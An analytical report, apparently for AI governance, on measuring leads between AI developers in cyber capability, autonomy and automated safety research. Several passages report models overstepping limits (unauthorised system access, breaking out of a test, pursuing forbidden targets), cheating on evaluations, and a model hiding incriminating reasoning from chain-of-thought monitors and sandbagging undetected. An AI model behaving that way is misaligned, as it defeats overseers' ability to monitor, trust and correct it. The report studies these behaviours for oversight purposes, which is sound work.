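For cyber, as for biological weapons, A needs to know when the capability will reach people who can use it without safeguards, most likely through open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the open-weight lag at 4 to 7 months, which it describes as time for defenders to prepare. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, on its general index.

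The two studies differ in too many ways to show that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general capability.

| | Epoch AI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | General capability, with almost no cyber tests | Narrow hacking tasks and cyber ranges |
| Open-weight models | The best one available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) and GLM-5.2 (June) |
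| Test for having caught up | The closed model is not significantly better | Performance is similar |
| Start of the lag | The last day on which the best closed model was not significantly better | The matching closed model's release date |
| Result | 4 months on average | 4 to 7 months |

The choice of starting date alone can change the measured lag. Suppose a closed model comes out on 1 January and a clearly better one replaces it at the frontier on 1 March. On 1 May, an open-weight model matches the January one. Counting from the January release, as AISI does, the lag is four months. By Epoch AI's rule, the lag is two months on 1 May and grows daily until a better open-weight model appears.

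Epoch AI also uses a lenient test for catching up. An open-weight model passes if it beats the closed one in at least 5 percent of the samples that represent the uncertainty in Epoch AI's scores. Epoch AI calculates that the average lag would be six months instead of four if the open-weight model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's. That two-month difference spans most of AISI's range.

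The changes over time are more informative, because each organisation compares its results with its own earlier ones. The lag AISI measured was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and has since shrunk, while the lag Epoch AI measured has grown slightly from three months. Open-weight models may therefore be catching up faster in cyber than in general. But AISI compared them with closed models released no later than February 2026, and it warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

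### One model, several lags

A fairer comparison would use the same evaluator, model and method for both kinds of capability, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. CAISI used a method similar to Epoch AI's to estimate models' abilities twice, once from all its tests and once from the cyber tests alone. It found that GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, and similar in cyber to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only four months earlier.

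When the methods match, the open-weight model is closer to the frontier in cyber than in general capability, the opposite of what the Epoch AI and AISI figures seemed to imply. AISI also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on its narrow tasks. This comparison covers only one model, and "similar to" is imprecise enough that either lag could be off by a month or two. But anyone who used the general lag for cyber would have overestimated the time defenders had by two months.

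A single model can perform unevenly across individual benchmarks. CAISI ran the closed models without their outer layer of safeguards, so refusals should not distort the comparison much.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | 38.1 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | 39.3 | 48.4 |
| PortBench (software, unpublished test) | 41.7 | 60.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software, public test) | 75.3 | 87.1 |
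| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.9 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 |

GLM-5.2 looks level with Opus 4.8 in science and mathematics, where both score close to the maximum, so the tests can't separate them. It is well behind in hacking and software. Z.ai placed the model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have trained for.

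The gap between a developer's claims and outside tests was larger still for DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. It was about two months behind the frontier on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind on CAISI's, which weight five domains equally and include unpublished tests. AISI estimated that it was five months behind on narrow hacking tasks. A board could therefore cite a source for a delay of two, five or eight months.

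The lag also depends on what level of performance counts as having a capability. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed "The Last Ones" in 1 of 10 attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. Mythos Preview first did so about three months earlier, so that was the lag if a single success is enough. But on average Kimi K3 reached only step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In ExploitBench, it never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best models averaged 20 out of 41.

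An attacker who can retry may not need a reliable model. A model that succeeds 1 time in 10 has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Attempts are also cheaper with open-weight models. AISI estimates that a full run on a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.6, but $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is also open-weight. But retrying doesn't help if the model never succeeds, and a real security team might notice any of the failed attempts.

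Release dates can make a lead look longer or shorter than it is. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, because of the cyber risk, so Z.ai had the capability before the public did. Closed developers also hold models back, which makes their true lead longer than the public one. A should probably assume four months between a closed model's release and an open-weight model with similar narrow hacking skills, which is as long as the delay it is considering. If A releases its model first and delays afterwards, the delay may use up all the time defenders have. If A keeps the model unreleased and lets defenders use it during the delay, they start earlier.

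### METR's time horizon

GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's narrow tasks and seven months behind on its ranges. This may be because it has caught up faster in hacking skill than in autonomy, which ranges test by requiring a model to plan and keep going for many steps. AISI can't confirm this, because a model that stalls halfway may lack the skill for the next step or may have lost track of the plan. AISI also has few ranges, so it treats their results as weaker evidence.

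The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, fits a curve in which a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and usually reports the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The horizon therefore doesn't measure how long the model itself takes, or how long it can safely be left unsupervised.

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, so a ten-hour horizon is little evidence that a model could run a laboratory or a purchasing department for a day. AISI describes software engineering as related to cyber but broader. From METR's results, AISI calculates that the 80 percent horizon has doubled about every four months since late 2024, which is close to its own figure of 4.7 months for cyber. The two abilities have grown at similar rates across the industry, but the same developer doesn't necessarily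 lead in both.

A model's 80 percent horizon is always shorter than its 50 percent horizon, and the gap is wider when its success rate falls more gradually as tasks get longer. Suppose A's model has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 3.2 hours, while B's model, whose success rate falls more steeply, has horizons of 10 hours and 3.8 hours. If both horizons double every four months, A is 2.7 months ahead at 50 percent and B is one month ahead at 80 percent.

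Which figure to use depends on how easily someone can check the result. The 50 percent horizon is informative for a task such as finding a security flaw, where a failed attempt has little consequence and a success is obvious. For work that nobody checks until the end, even an 80 percent success rate is low. A model with an 80 percent chance of completing each task will complete five in a row only about a third of the time.

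Long horizons are also hard to measure. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough. Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. At one doubling every four months, about a year and a half of progress separates the lowest and highest figures. A rival with a horizon of 15 hours could be ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol or more than a year behind it.

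If a model finds a shortcut to the answer, METR doesn't learn whether it could have done the task without it, and no scoring rule can fully fix that. Counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, and counting it as a success may overstate it. An evaluator comparing A and B should at least use the same rule for both and publish the result under each alternative rule. If the leader changes with the rule, the evaluator should call it a tie.

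### Ability, reliability and inclination

The cheating also points to a distinction that a horizon can't capture, between ability (what a model can do at its best), reliability (how often it succeeds) and inclination (what it tends to do unasked or against its instructions). During 2026, several models under test went beyond their instructions and accessed systems without permission. Those incidents required ability, but many models with similar ability could have behaved differently.

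OpenAI measured how inclined models are to go after forbidden targets by placing tempting ones near the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after them in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. Astra is much better at hacking, so the more capable model behaved better on this test.

In simulations reported in September, however, AISI found that Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI and AISI tested Astra in different situations, and a model could respect explicit restrictions in one and overreach in the other. An evaluation of a model's inclinations covers only the temptations its designers thought of, so it would be unwise to treat either result as a general measure of Astra's character.

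The Decoder reports that AISI found no clear link across developers between how capable a model was and how often it broke the rules of its cyber tests. Assessors therefore can't infer from a model's time horizon whether it is more or less inclined to break rules, and have to measure that separately.

A lead may also become harder to measure. OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation on purpose, it could avoid detection. OpenAI mostly saw this when it pushed the model to evade monitoring, so it isn't evidence that Astra hides things by choice. But a low rate of observed violations is weaker evidence of good behavior when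 the model is better at concealing them.

### Is it good to lead in autonomy?

A more autonomous model lets A run more experiments with the same staff, including safety experiments, and may speed up A's AI research. Being ahead also gives A the first chance to study how such systems fail. These benefits suggest that a careful developer should want to lead in autonomy.

The model can also harm A before any customer uses it, because it works inside A's network, often with access to A's code and computers. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the growing risk to developing and testing capable models internally, as well as to releasing them. A rival six months behind doesn't yet face as much of this danger, and it can learn from A's accidents.

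Better behaviour doesn't necessarily make the leader safer, because greater autonomy encourages A to use its model more. Suppose A's model seriously oversteps its instructions once in 10,000 tasks and B's does so twice, but A runs 100,000 tasks a month and B runs 10,000. A then has ten serious incidents a month and B has two. If A's monitoring stops 90 percent of them, one gets through. If A's next model is better at hiding its reasoning and monitoring stops only 80 percent, two get through, even though the model oversteps no more often.

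Such incidents can also reduce A's lead. After its models broke out of a test in July, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs until late August. Two weeks is more than a quarter of Astra's 1.7-month lead on Epoch AI's general index in September. OpenAI used the pause for useful safety work on stronger isolation, monitoring and alignment training, but the timing was the result of an accident.

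A lead in autonomy is therefore both an advantage and a hazard, and which is greater depends on how well A can supervise its models. A judge who credits A with such a lead should ask for its 50 and 80 percent horizons, the rate at which its models overstep their instructions, and the share of those cases that its monitoring catches. If A can't supply the last two, its board has a reason to slow down even if B is equally capable, because the system that might cause harm is already running on A's computers.

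## Measuring the ability to do safety research

If A slows down, the benefit depends on how much safety work it can finish before B catches up. Suppose A has a three-month lead, and its AI systems let its safety team do four times the normal amount of work. If A uses the whole lead, it gets twelve months' worth of safety work. With a six-month lead but only one and a half times the normal output, it would get nine months' worth, so the shorter lead would be more useful.

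That multiplication assumes all the work speeds up equally, but some steps have to happen in sequence. Researchers can't study how a long training run changed a model until the run has finished, however many AI agents they have. People also need to check the results, and they may not be able to check four times as much. The table shows how each limit changes the comparison.

| Assumption | Three months at 4 times normal output | Six months at 1.5 times normal output |
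|---|---|---|
| Everything speeds up | 12 months' worth | 9 months' worth |
| Two months of the delay go at normal speed whatever A does | 6 months' worth | 8 months' worth |
| People can check only twice the normal output | 6 months' worth | 9 months' worth |

With either limit, the longer lead is better. The table also leaves out tasks whose success is hard to verify. If A's agents write a hundred reports and nobody can tell which ones are right, A may not know any more than it did before.

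### An automated safety researcher

The most detailed evidence on how well AI can do safety research comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They first published the study in August 2026 under the less cautious title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The study came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme and used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8.

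The agents tried to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of other models:

- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- complying with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in disguise
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
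- reward hacking, or exploiting the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose a small open-weight model that had plenty of room to improve. Four agents surveyed existing research, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each picked a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard. Another copy of Opus 4.8 read their code and rejected any method that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

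Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would have closed half the gap. An agent's overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, so it couldn't do well by ignoring one. With two benchmarks, closing 80 percent of one gap and 20 percent of the other gives an overall score of 40 percent, but if the second gap doesn't close at all, the score is zero.

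According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also mostly helped in Petri, a tool in which one AI system talks to another and tries to provoke bad behaviour.

The results in the paper's appendix are less favourable than Anthropic's summary, which claims that these fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if its 95 percent confidence interval on one of three general tests fell entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to count. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. A company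 selling the model would probably notice this alignment tax.

### The comparison with 28 people

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. All had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. On all seven failures, the best agent method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass it.

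Anthropic views the result "less as a direct comparison" than as evidence for dividing the work, with AI finding promising methods and people refining them. The people in the study never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and learned from each result.

Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high. The unseen benchmark partly protects against this, because luck on one set of tests shouldn't carry over to another.

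The capability check also put people at a greater disadvantage. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check and scored above zero. A researcher who could have run the experiment once might have fixed the problem by training the model more gently.

The size of the agents' lead also depends on whether they are compared with the average researcher or the best one. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and people closed 20 percent, but the 20 percent is the average of six researchers' proposals. Anthropic also reports that the best agent method did 20 percent better than the best human one, which would put the best human method at roughly 60 to 70 percent. Both methods had the same core idea, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The agents' advantage on deception may therefore come more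 from repeated tuning than from better ideas.

Repeated tuning is still valuable, and agents can do a lot of it cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing power for training, while each person earned $150. But the "four times" in A's calculation can't be derived from this experiment. That would require giving people the same tools and chance to iterate as the agents, then comparing how long each group takes to reach the same result.

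### Related experiments

In an earlier experiment, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to work out how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. This problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

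That method and others like it may not work outside the laboratory. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they applied the idea badly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

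Chen and colleagues had more success with a production model. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 about 60 hours to write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Training on this data closed 65 percent of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was working to raise its score on the same kind of audit, while Anthropic's own training had to address many other problems. The result is encouraging for known failures, but it doesn't show that 60 hours of automated work could replace the whole process.

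*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also describes an agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks by retraining a model. All three studies involved Anthropic or its fellowship programme, so they don't independently confirm one another. They also can't show whether Anthropic is ahead in automated safety research, because none of them compares Claude with a rival's best model on the same research. All three teams have published their code, so an outside body such as AISI could run that comparison.

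### Is safety research a separate ability?

The agents read papers, wrote training code, ran experiments and kept what worked. The same work would have been capability research if the benchmark had measured mathematics instead of deception. A developer whose models are good at AI research in general will therefore probably also be good at this kind of automated safety research.

An older debate is about whether safety results can be separated from general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. A company could therefore present a general improvement in its models as progress on safety. If B's new model does better than A's on such a benchmark, it may simply be smarter.

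This finding is about how well models behave, not how well they do safety research. A model could be an excellent researcher and still be deceptive. The experiment by Chen and colleagues avoids the problem Ren and colleagues identified, because it compares the same small model before and after training. The model got worse at following instructions, so a general improvement probably doesn't explain its better safety scores.

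One position is that the same models speed up both safety and capabilities research, and that the lead that matters is in how a developer uses them. The opposing position is that the most important safety work depends on judgement, which models acquire later than the ability to write code and run experiments.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, 2026) gives the fullest case for the second position. It distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Capability researchers can usually train a model, test it and adjust the training, but safety researchers can't test a possibly dangerous model by giving it a real chance to cause a disaster. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results imply about the model they care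 about.

Combining the evidence is a second fuzzy task. Suppose ten papers each find that A's next model is safe, and each has a 20 percent chance of wrongly clearing an unsafe model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how the model works, and there is a 5 percent chance that the theory is false in a way that would make them all wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5 percent. The same agents may have written all ten papers, which would make shared mistakes more likely.

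Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human researchers make these mistakes too, but they expect AI mistakes to be harder to find, partly because developers train models to produce work that people approve of. This training removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents can also produce so much research that reviewers have to rush.

Cheating is easier to catch on crisp tasks. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Cheating may be more common on tasks where honest work brings little progress. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time on impossible coding tasks.

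Their argument rests mostly on reasoning, not on experiments with automated safety research. But METR was also less sure that Anthropic's acceleration extends to vaguer work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) similarly says that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure.

The first position seems right about much everyday safety work, such as fixing known failures and building tests. Handing that work to agents would leave people more time for the rest. But a delay ends with a fuzzy decision about whether the next model is safe enough, and experiments so far provide little evidence that AI makes that decision faster or better.

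If half of A's safety work speeds up four times and the other half doesn't speed up at all, A finishes the whole 1.6 times as fast. In a three-month delay, A would get 4.8 months' worth of work done instead of twelve. Making the agents ten times as fast instead of four would raise this only to about 5.5 months.

Automation could even reduce the amount of safety work a company can do during its lead. If it doubles B's pace, A's six-month lead lasts only three months. Working at 1.6 times its normal speed, A's safety team finishes 4.8 months' worth of work in those three months, compared with six months' worth if neither company had automated its research.

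### How much computing power goes to safety

A developer with excellent research agents gains little safety from them if it uses nearly all of them to build stronger models. Few companies publish figures on how they use their agents. Anthropic did so in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the September 2026 post that introduced its R&D Automation Index.

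Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of the computing power it used for AI research and development in one week in July went to safety work. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* that the company considers this estimate conservative, because it classified work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

Reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. Soni and Mint describe it as safety's share of the computing power used for AI-driven research. If so, Anthropic devotes twice as large a share of computing power to safety in its AI-driven research as in its research overall. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes the 12 percent as AI-driven work's share of all research computing, which would not measure safety work. The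 first reading has more support, but an evaluator should ask Anthropic before relying on it.

Even the 6 percent figure is hard to interpret. It covers only one week, so a single large experiment could change it. Some useful safety work, such as reading a model's reasoning or planning a test, takes many hours of human attention but little computing power. The share also doesn't measure the total amount devoted to safety, since 3 percent of a budget twice as large would be the same amount.

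The figure does show how much A could change during a delay. If A normally gives safety 6 percent of its research computing and then gives it everything, safety researchers have almost 17 times as much. If their output rose with the square root of computing power, which is only an assumption, it would be about four times the normal level. That would match the more favourable case at the start of this section, before allowing for waiting or checking. But A would have to move the computers to safety research, because if it only delays a release while capability research continues as before, safety still gets 6 percent.

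### What to ask a developer for

An evaluator who wants to know how much safety work a lead would buy should request the following, from both companies where possible:

- Results from each company's best internal model on the same automated safety research tasks, with the same target models, computing budget and time limit. The results should include any loss of general capability, all failed attempts and all detected cheating.
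- Evidence that the resulting methods work on the company's production models, using a test that the agents weren't trying to improve.
- Results on fuzzy research with a known answer. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes and code from a completed project that is too recent to be in their training data, then comparing their progress with that of the people who did it.
- The share of errors that reviewers catch when testers deliberately plant them in AI-written safety research, and the number of results still waiting for a person to check them.
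- The amount and share of research computing spent on safety over several months, with separate figures for AI-driven work and a stated rule for work that serves both purposes.
- Separate estimates of how much AI speeds up safety teams and capability teams, which Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track. Uplift surveys are a cheap start if both teams answer the same questions.
- A plan for the delay, listing the studies the company would run, the shortest time each could take, and the people and computers it would move to them.

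The first item can express a lead in safety research as a ratio of speeds. If A's agents need six hours to close 40 percent of a safety gap and B's need twelve, A's are twice as fast at that task. An evaluator should not apply that factor to all of A's safety work, because A may have no advantage on the third and fourth items.

A can prepare the plan without any information from B. If the plan includes a study that takes at least five months, a four-month delay will end before the results arrive, and A's board should know that before it votes.

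## Judging a developer that leads in some domains and trails in others

Suppose an evaluator finds that developer A is six months ahead of developer B in cyber capabilities and three months ahead in autonomy, but one month behind in automated AI research. A's board is considering a four-month delay. Whether A is ahead overall depends on how the board combines the three numbers.

### Five rules

| Rule | Who leads | What has to be true for it to work | A's lead in the example |
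|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | The developer that is ahead in every domain | The list of domains is complete | None |
| Weighted average | The developer with the higher average, after weighting each domain by importance | A month in one domain can make up for a month in another | 2.7 months, with equal weights |
| Smallest lead | The developer that is ahead even in its weakest critical domain | The board knows which domains are critical and can measure all of them | One month behind |
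| Largest lead | The developer with the biggest lead in any domain | Being first in one domain is enough | 6 months |
| Separate leads | A different answer for each decision, using the smallest lead in the domains it affects | The decisions really are separate | 6 months for one decision, one month behind for another |

Dominance requires no weights or common unit, but it often doesn't identify an overall leader. If a coin toss decided the leader in each of six domains, one of the two developers would lead in all six only about 3 percent of the time. Dominance is more common than that in practice because abilities tend to rise together, but it becomes rarer with each domain the board adds.

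The weighted average always gives a result, but it can hide the most important weakness. A's average lead of 2.7 months includes its deficit in AI research, which could soon erase its leads in the other two domains.

The smallest lead is the most cautious basis for deciding whether a delay is safe. Its main flaw is that it exaggerates measurement error. Suppose developer A is truly four months ahead in six domains, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of two months. On average, the smallest measured lead would be only about 1.5 months, and the largest would be about 6.5. Measurement error alone could therefore make a four-month delay look reckless or easy, depending on whether it is judged by the smallest or the largest lead.

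The largest lead helps identify the danger that A will meet first. It is too generous as a test of who is ahead, since almost every serious developer leads in something. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead* would count a Chinese company as having taken the lead only if it came first on a major, broad leaderboard, not just on a narrow task. This much stricter test is reasonable for judging reputation, but a narrow win in hacking could matter more for safety than first place overall.

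If leads are measured separately, A's board would consider which domains each decision affects. If A holds back a model because of its hacking ability, the six-month cyber lead matters. If A stops training new models, progress stops in every domain, so its deficit in AI research matters too. A could therefore hold back the release for four months but couldn't pause training without falling further behind in AI research.

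This is the best of the five rules for a board, though it takes more work. One weakness is that decisions affect one another. For example, a company that holds back a release gives up revenue it might have spent on computing power for research. A board could also describe a decision so narrowly that it leaves out the inconvenient domain.

### When one strength can make up for another

A weighted average makes sense only if strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Even within a single domain, strength in one skill sometimes can't make up for weakness in another. As Epoch AI explains, a cyberattacker has to find a vulnerability and then build an exploit for it, so excelling at one doesn't help much without the other.

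The *Cyber Weapon Index* from Booz Allen, an American consultancy, averages a model's score for finding flaws in software with its score for how far it gets through a complete intrusion. A model that scores 90 and 10 gets the same index, 50, as one that scores 50 on both. Multiplying is better than averaging when every step has to work. If these scores were success rates for two steps that an attack requires, the uneven model would succeed 9 percent of the time and the even one 25 percent.

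But an attacker can use more than one model. If B's model finds flaws 90 percent of the time and C's model exploits them 90 percent of the time, an attacker with access to both could succeed 81 percent of the time, even though each company could honestly report that its own model is weak at half of the job.

Strength in AI research can make up for weakness elsewhere, but this takes time. If developer A is three months behind in cyber and its research systems double its pace, it catches up in three months. It can't catch up this way during a delay that stops capability work, but it can use the same systems for safety research, and faster safety work partly makes up for a short lead.

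A's cyber skill can also offset B's if A gives defenders access to its model, but A's skill in mathematics does not make B's hacking less dangerous. A board that plans to average two domains should first ask whether strength in one would reduce the danger from the other before the delay ends.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it called "the world's most advanced models for coding and knowledge work" (Zeeb, 2026, *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 Benchmarks Explained*). Two days later, OpenAI introduced Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra*) and claimed that it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*).

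Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which presents the company's November model, has results for all three models. The table below includes every test for which Anthropic gives percentage scores for both companies on the same tasks. It also includes the general index, on which Fable 5.2 scores 174 according to Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data.

| Test | Reported by | GPT-6 Astra (September) | Fable 5.1 (September) | Fable 5.2 (November) |
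|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI (general capability, in points) | Epoch AI, September; Globaia, November | 167 | 165 | 174 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | Anthropic, November | 42.8 | 32.4 | 49.1 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | Anthropic, November | 65.5 | 56.3 | 69.9 |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | Anthropic, November | 41.4 | 31.4 | 51.4 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | Anthropic, November | 68.1 | 52.6 | 74.6 |
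| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | Anthropic, November | 79.5 | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| RoboDojo Sim (robotics) | Anthropic, November | 29.8 | 27.6 | 64.9 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (knowledge work) | Anthropic, November | 52.0 | 61.5 | 66.1 |
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | Anthropic, November | 20.8 | 17.9 | 41.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam with tools (expert questions) | Anthropic, November | 57.2 | 65.6 | 74.2 |
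| Chartography (reading charts) | Anthropic, November | 71.0 | 44.8 | 73.4 |

Anthropic chose these tests and ran the robotics one itself, so they aren't a neutral sample. Even so, OpenAI led on seven of the ten in September. The calculations below use only those ten and leave out the ECI, because it already combines many tests.

| Rule | GPT-6 Astra against Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra against Fable 5.2 |
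|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Nobody | Anthropic |
| Equal-weight average | OpenAI, by 5.5 points | Anthropic, by 12.6 points |
| Smallest lead, if all ten tests are critical | Nobody | Anthropic, by 2.4 points |
| Largest lead | OpenAI, by 26.2 points | Anthropic, by 35.1 points |
| Separate leads | Depends on the decision | Anthropic wherever there is a result |

All the rules give the same result for Fable 5.2 because its developer leads on every test, and so also has the better average and a positive smallest lead. For September the rules give different results, and some of those depend heavily on which capabilities count as critical. If only coding and scientific research are critical, as rough stand-ins for automated AI research, OpenAI's smallest lead is 9.2 points. If computer use is critical too, no developer leads, because Fable 5.1 was four points ahead on that test.

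Three decisions OpenAI might have faced in September illustrate the case for judging leads separately. In deciding whether to pause AI research, it could have looked to coding and scientific research, where it was ahead. In deciding whether to let its models work with less supervision, it could have looked to computer use and freelance projects, but it led in one and trailed in the other. The ten tests provided no relevant evidence for deciding whether to hold back a model because of its hacking or biological skills.

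A percentage point also means something different on each test, so the averages are hard to interpret, and how long a lead lasts is a better measure. Anthropic also lists Claude Opus 5.5, which it released within three weeks of GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 had already passed Astra on four of the seven tests where OpenAI led Fable 5.1, including one of the coding tests. Fable 5.2 passed Astra on the other three in November. The 26-point gap in reading charts and the 9-point gap on FrontierSWE therefore each lasted a little over two months.

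A four-month delay would have erased each of OpenAI's leads on these tests. These leads are measured from public release dates, and Anthropic's staff presumably had the models earlier, so the real leads were probably shorter.

Anthropic's position didn't last either. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, but Fable's covered only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine that had triggered a fallback model. If Fable averaged 50 percent on those 113, perfect scores on the other nine would have raised its average by less than four points. The exclusions alone therefore probably don't explain the gap, though the two models also ran at different reasoning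 settings.

CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* reports that the new model also gained nine points on Terminal-Bench-Science. Adding that to the earlier Astra's 68.1 gives about 77, compared with 74.6 for Fable 5.2 and 75.3 for Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer safeguards. The sum combines figures from two companies that may have tested differently, but the new results are enough to doubt that Anthropic still led on everything less than three weeks after it released Fable 5.2.

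These results don't show that OpenAI leads on everything, since the other nine tests have no published score here for GPT-6.2 Astra. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Epoch AI found the two companies "neck and neck" on the general index. Anyone judging general capability at the end of November should have called it a tie.

Such reversals are normal. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier in June. By September, OpenAI was claiming 98 percent for GPT-6 Astra. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that Astra also made a small gain on Epoch AI's set of open Erdős problems, which mathematicians haven't solved. According to Globaia, the record on the general index has passed from one company to another 12 times since March 2023. Excluding GPT-4's first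 year at the top, each lead has lasted less than three months on average.

### The domains with no comparable result

The comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic is most detailed on chart reading and robotics, which matter least for safety and were not among the six candidate capabilities. Most of the six have no published head-to-head result for the companies' latest models.

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra at its High level for automated AI research. According to thezvi, the tests behind the rating include explaining why experiments at OpenAI failed and writing fast programs for an OpenAI chip. Anthropic's models can't easily take either test. Another test, cutting the time needed to train a small language model, would be easier to run on both companies' models. The best evidence about Anthropic is METR's estimate of its pace, and nobody has published a comparable estimate for OpenAI.

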